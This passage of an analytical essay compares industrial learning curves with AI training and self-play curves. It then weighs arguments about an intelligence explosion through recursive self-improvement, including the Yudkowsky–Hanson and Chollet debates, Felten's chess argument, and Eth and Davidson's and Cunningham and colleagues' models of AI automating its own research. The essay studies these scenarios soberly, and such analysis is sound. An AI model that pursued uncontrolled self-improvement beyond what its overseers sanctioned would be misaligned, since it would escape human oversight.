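The limits differ as well. Wright's formula has no minimum, and although a factory can't build a plane with no labour, costs can fall for a long time before that matters. Connect Four networks, by contrast, did reach perfect play, and a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022), a model of how people acquire skills, describes a learner whose gains run out as skill approaches the difficulty of a fixed task. If the speed of learning depends only on the remaining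 gap, the gap shrinks exponentially. If learning also slows as time passes, the gap shrinks as a power law.

Language models that train on a fixed set of problems resemble this learner. Self-play systems resemble it only near perfect play, because until then their opponent improves with them.

Firms can lose what they have learned. The labour needed to build each B-17 rose by more than a third as Boeing's plant wound down. On an 80% curve, that is equivalent to undoing about 1.4 doublings of cumulative output, or losing more than 60% of the plant's experience. Part of the rise may have come from running a large plant at a low rate, so the loss of skill was probably smaller.

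AI systems can get worse while still gaining experience. A baseline run by Khatri and colleagues became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the model's answers were reaching the length limit. Self-taught reasoning and copying without a check can also make a model worse.

Novikov proves that in his general model of learning, a curve cannot fall unless the learner forgets or the situations it faces change. A factory can forget by losing its workers. In self-taught reasoning, the situations change because the model's own successes determine what it practises next. In Novikov's model, forgetting can also cause a plateau. If a learner masters a new situation 90% of the time when it comes up, but forgets a mastered one 10% of the time, it levels off at 90% however much it practises.

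Developers can undo damage to a model by returning to a saved copy, a remedy that firms lack. When one training method made the 8-billion-weight model unstable, Khatri and colleagues recovered by restarting from an earlier copy. With the larger Scout model, the instability came back after every restart, since restoring a copy doesn't remove the cause.

### Averages that no learner follows

Psychologists have argued for decades over the shape of human practice curves. People get faster with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly, and early work favoured a power law much like Wright's. According to *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), the power law came from averaging over people whose individual curves were closer to exponential, with each trial removing the same share of the time that practice could still save. In a clear majority of the experimental set-ups it covers, the paper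 found support for a delayed exponential, in which the speed-up takes some practice to get going.

*Power laws of learning and forgetting* proves how averaging can create the power law. Suppose each student's error rate after t sessions is e^(−μt), where μ is that student's learning rate. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible bell-like or falling curve with shape a and scale b, the average error rate is exactly

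(1 + b × t)^(−a).

With a and b both equal to 1, the average error rate is 1/(1 + t). After ten sessions it is still 9%, but the median student's error rate is only 0.1%. The slowest tenth of students make more than two-thirds of the remaining errors, and their slow progress gives the average its long tail. In simulations with 20 sessions, a power law fitted the average better than an exponential when there were more than a few students. The average stays exactly exponential only if all students learn at the same rate.

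Each game frontier joins the best points of many runs, so it is neither an average nor the path of any single run. The scaling does not seem to depend on a few lucky runs, since Neumann and Gros found the same scaling after averaging each network size over several runs with different random starting points. The frontier is the right curve for a developer choosing a budget, but it would badly mislead anyone predicting what happens if an existing run continues.

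Pass rates share the flaw more directly, because each one is an average over problems of different difficulty. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* notes that even a single student can show a power law when the items to be learned differ. Fogelson and colleagues cite a similar argument about repeated attempts at a test. On one problem, the chance that k independent attempts all fail shrinks exponentially, as (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the problems' values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average over all problems is

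1 / (k + 1),

which is a power law. One attempt leaves 50% of problems unsolved, 3 leave 25% and 1,023 leave 0.1%.

The S-curves of Khatri and colleagues average over 1,000 held-out problems. Within one curve, some problems may go from almost never solved to almost always solved over a short stretch of training, while others barely change. The curve can therefore predict overall performance well but describe poorly how the model learns any one problem. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of machine learning research, similarly warns about studies that average hundreds or thousands of curves and recommends studying individual ones.

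Novikov argues that a curve's shape mostly reflects the learner's surroundings. In the simplest version of his model, a learner masters each situation the first time it comes up, and its error is the chance that the next situation is new. With 1,000 equally common situations, the error falls exponentially, to about 37% after 1,000 encounters, 14% after 2,000 and 2% after 4,000. If the situations' frequencies instead fall as 1/rank², the error drops by about 29% with each doubling of encounters, because many rare situations always remain unmet. To produce an 80% industrial curve, the frequencies would have to fall roughly as 1/rank^1.47.

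In this account, factories and game-playing networks could have similar curves because both meet a few common situations and many rare ones. The model leaves out transfer from one situation to another, which is neural networks' main strength. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) analyses a similar toy model and finds a power law of sorts for almost any unlimited list of situations, even when their frequencies fall exponentially, though usually with an exponent near 1. Novikov also shows that differences between learners, between situations and in how fast parts of a network learn can all produce the same curve. A shared straight line is therefore weak evidence that firms and AI systems improve for the same reason.

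### Do the gains diminish as they do in industry?

The strongest argument that AI escapes industrial diminishing returns starts with Hex, where an exponent of 1.25 means that doubling the compute multiplies playing strength by about 2.4. On an 80% industrial learning curve, doubling total spending raises output per hour of labour by only about 39%. An AI developer also doesn't have to wait for customers before gaining more experience, can go back to a saved copy when training goes wrong, and can sometimes find a better method that reduces the compute needed for further progress. In a game with no practical limit on playing strength, against rivals who also keep improving, each doubling of compute might stay as valuable as the last.

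The best argument against a shared law starts with Hex being an exception. The other measured game exponents lie between 0.37 and 0.60, and even in Hex, improvement ended at perfect play on boards no larger than 9×9. Extra playing strength also matters less and less against a fixed opponent, whereas a factory that halves its unit cost can build twice as many planes with the same labour, whatever its starting cost.

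The case against a shared law is even stronger for language models. Within a run, they improve along an S-curve that has a ceiling, while Wright's law has none. Loops that work in rounds have mostly stopped improving before they reach three doublings.

The remaining possibility is that larger language models reach higher ceilings, and that these ceilings follow a power law, as they do for the game networks. With similar training settings, the fitted ceiling was 71% for Scout and 61% for the 8-billion-weight model. This is encouraging, but a power law can be fitted to any two such points, and the two models also differ in design.

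## What do these curves say about an intelligence explosion?

These curves are only indirect evidence about an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds itself up because AI does the research. Nearly all of them track systems that gain skill under a training method that people designed. An explosion would require AI systems to improve the method itself, with each generation improving it faster than the one before.

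The British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers now usually call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI's abilities to its development, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

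AlphaGo Zero got better at Go, but DeepMind's researchers had written its search, loss function and training schedule, and the program could not change them. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with a fiftieth of the compute because a person, David Wu, had improved the method. An intelligence explosion would need AI to make improvements like Wu's. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists training on self-generated data and conducting AI research as separate ways for AI to take part in its own improvement, and evidence about the first does not necessarily apply to the second.

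### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), nevertheless took AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI could advance very fast. He had debated the economist Robin Hanson over whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event both call "foom". As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected progress to depend on knowledge that accumulates slowly and on specialised parts from many companies.

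AlphaGo Zero seemed to need neither. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, pointed out that it used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries and played better as a result, with a simpler design than its predecessor. Within two years, Go programs had gone from much weaker than professionals to much stronger, and no program had redesigned itself along the way. Yudkowsky concluded that AI doesn't need self-improvement to make gains that look like foom. He granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and expected sceptics to answer that the real world is full of facts that are much harder to learn.

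Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could improve across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at specific jobs, such as sorting lists, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as one more. He argued that most real problems still take complicated combinations of such tools, so the architecture of any one of them matters less. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he added that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances and big ones are rare. He conceded that neither view could easily be proven wrong.

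AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are more impressive as a measure of its hardware than of its learning. At an hour a game, one person would need about 560 years without a break to play as many games. AlphaGo Zero learned slowly per game, but it finished quickly because its machines played quickly and scoring a game by the rules of Go takes almost no computation.

Language models have since supported Yudkowsky on one point, because one fairly simple kind of network now handles a very wide range of tasks. He later wrote that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity this took. But he also concluded that AI might spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence if systems can reach and exceed human level just by growing larger, without recursive self-improvement. This weakens the case for a sudden explosion.

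### Chollet's friction

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. For example, better robots help build better robots, and richer investors can invest more. He argued that some other part of the system always becomes a bottleneck, so progress ends up linear or S-shaped. He considered science the closest parallel to a self-improving AI. In his judgment, physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, while researchers needed longer and longer training to master increasingly narrow fields.

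Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that linear progress can't explain the exponential growth of world economic output, and that intelligent agents work around bottlenecks. He broadly accepted that science has recently advanced linearly, but attributed this to human institutions. He also guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster would speed up progress only about fiftyfold. Since that guess already allows for a lot of friction, the dispute is partly about how much friction reduces the gain.

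The economic record refutes the claim that such loops can never grow exponentially, but it doesn't show that they can do so unaided, because the number of researchers grew as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. It also gives an example of what Chollet called counter-reactions, the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

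### Three kinds of growth

Whether a loop fizzles or explodes depends on how its speed changes as it advances. Let A be the level of AI capability, and suppose that

growth rate of A = k × A^p.

The power p determines how much a better system speeds up further progress. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. In the table, k is 1 and A starts at 1.

| p | Shape | Time for each doubling of A, compared with the last | A at time 1 | A at time 1.9 | A at time 10 |
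|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 2 times as long | 2 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.4 times as long | 2.3 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | Exponential | The same | 2.7 | 6.7 | 22,026 |
| 1.5 | Vertical at time 2 | 0.7 times as long | 4 | 400 | No value |

With p below 1, AI still helps to improve AI, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p above 1, the doublings speed up enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit must end this pattern before then. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord compares this to exponential growth, which is often a good model of the early part of an S-curve.

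Ord also shows that powers of A don't cover every case. If the growth rate is A × log A, growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes vertical, that is, infinite at a fixed date. A vertical rise also requires the time to build each successor AI to shrink towards zero. If building one always takes at least a month, for example, capability can grow faster and faster without becoming vertical.

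### Felten's argument from chess

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote on the blog of CITP, the university's technology policy centre, that designing machines may resemble playing chess. The Elo ratings of the best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although both computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially. Suppose, then, that a machine's skill at design grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, so that

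growth rate of intelligence = k × log(intelligence).

Intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T × log T, barely faster than a straight line. A machine a million times as intelligent as the first would make progress only twice as fast as one a thousand times as intelligent. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works like this, though he didn't claim to have proved it, and he thought that people who expect an explosion had to show why it doesn't.

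His formula assumes that skill rises with the logarithm of the input, which chess results support, and that each unit of design skill adds a fixed amount of intelligence. If each unit added a fixed percentage instead, the growth rate would be A × log A, and progress would be faster than exponential. Chess results can't show whether the gain is a fixed amount or a fixed percentage, because chess programs don't design their successors.

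The choice of scale matters just as much. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, but a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in playing strength, so someone who prefers to measure playing strength could describe the same record as an exponential success. On a logarithmic scale, growth at the rate A × log A looks only exponential. A vertical rise is harder to hide, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. But a bounded measure, such as a pass rate, can't show such a rise.

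### Returns to software research

One way to avoid this problem is to measure AI by how much research it can do on the same hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson take this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can already do every task in AI research, hold the hardware fixed, and ask whether better software alone would make progress accelerate. They count everything except the hardware as software, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model.

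In their example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the whole infinite series of doublings takes eight months.

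Eth and Davidson use r for the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes more. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which still improves software about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

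Their evidence comes from Epoch AI's comparisons of gains in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Only chess, the field Felten chose, is below the threshold. Eth and Davidson raise the figures to allow for gains that efficiency doesn't measure, such as new abilities, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because fixed hardware would probably make discoveries harder. That range includes values above and below 1, so both outcomes remain possible. The number of researchers in a field is also a crude measure of effort.

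### Experiments need compute

The reason for that last reduction is also the main objection to a software explosion: some of the progress credited to researchers' thinking may have come from hardware. The estimates are based on years in which researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

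Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of thinking and experiments. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the number of experiments stays fixed, effort rises by only 41%, and r has to exceed 2 before progress accelerates. If better software also halves the compute each experiment needs, twice as many experiments can run, so effort doubles and the threshold returns to 1.

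Eth and Davidson expect something like the second case. More efficient training reduces the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. They could also learn from small trials, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

Small trials can mislead, however, as the short test runs of Wu and of Khatri and colleagues showed. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms behind pretraining have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best new ideas work only in larger models, a company with fixed hardware would eventually stop benefiting from them. But perhaps researchers looked for ideas that suit large models because compute was growing, and would have found others if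 it had not.

The largest models take months to train, which adds another delay. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to speed up training. For example, a thirtyfold gain could cut training time to a third and make the model ten times larger. For progress to become vertical in Ord's sense, companies would have to keep shortening the whole cycle in this way.

### Tasks without a cheap verifier

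Self-play in Go needed no human data, and David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the same can become true of AI in general. Human text limits a system to what people already know, but a system can discover things they don't know by learning from the results of its own actions. AlphaProof is one of their examples. Outside games and mathematics, they propose basing the reward on real-world measurements, such as a person's heart rate or the carbon dioxide level in the air.

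Those measurements are independent of the model, as a verifier should be, but they are slow. A chess program learns the result of a game in seconds, while a health plan may take months to show its effect and a climate policy takes years, and many other causes affect the outcome in the meantime. A system can't generate millions of such trials overnight. Training loops that rely on the model's own judgment instead have mostly stopped improving after a few rounds.

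AI research includes both kinds of work. Checking whether a change makes a model run faster takes little compute, but checking whether a new network design is better may take a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms, programming and mathematics, while its value in the rest of the economy grows much more slowly. Hanson made a similar argument about AlphaGo Zero, although a narrow system might still discover a way of learning that helps everywhere.

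Such an acceleration can also end. Suppose two steps each account for half of a model's training compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no compute at all, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

### What the latest measurements add

Figures from AI companies show a steep rise in the use of AI for research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the company's move from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that write whole files. Anthropic's model, Claude, now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That doesn't mean research output rose eightfold, and Anthropic's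 staff put their own productivity gain at about fourfold.

Anthropic also compared how well its models and human researchers choose what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. This result matters more for Chollet's argument than the amount of code does, because judgment about what to try is one of the most likely bottlenecks.

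The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026), a software developer, posted on his blog in September. Most of the rise came after mid-July, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart doesn't show how much faster their research goes as a result.

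Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn such figures into a test. Progress accelerates by itself, with compute and staff fixed, if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1.

The first factor is essentially Eth and Davidson's r. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate the third factor at about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, the second factor has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Rescaling the index would change the second and third factors in opposite directions and leave the product the same, so the test avoids the scale problem in Felten's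 argument.

Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If the fourfold gain in productivity is right, and all of it came in that period, the gain per point was about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Both per-point figures are below the threshold, which would have required a total gain of roughly tenfold.

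The threshold is much less certain than the comparison suggests. The researchers cite one estimate that algorithms across the whole training process improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than the calculation assumes, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

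A second method in the same paper suggests a slower loop. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a factor of about 0.15 to 0.3. For the response to reach 15%, running AI would have to take up at least half of all research spending. The paper reports finding no public figures for that share and describes the factor as out of date, but OpenAI's rising spending on agents is a move toward a larger share.

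Cunningham and colleagues expect each point of capability to be worth more as models improve, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
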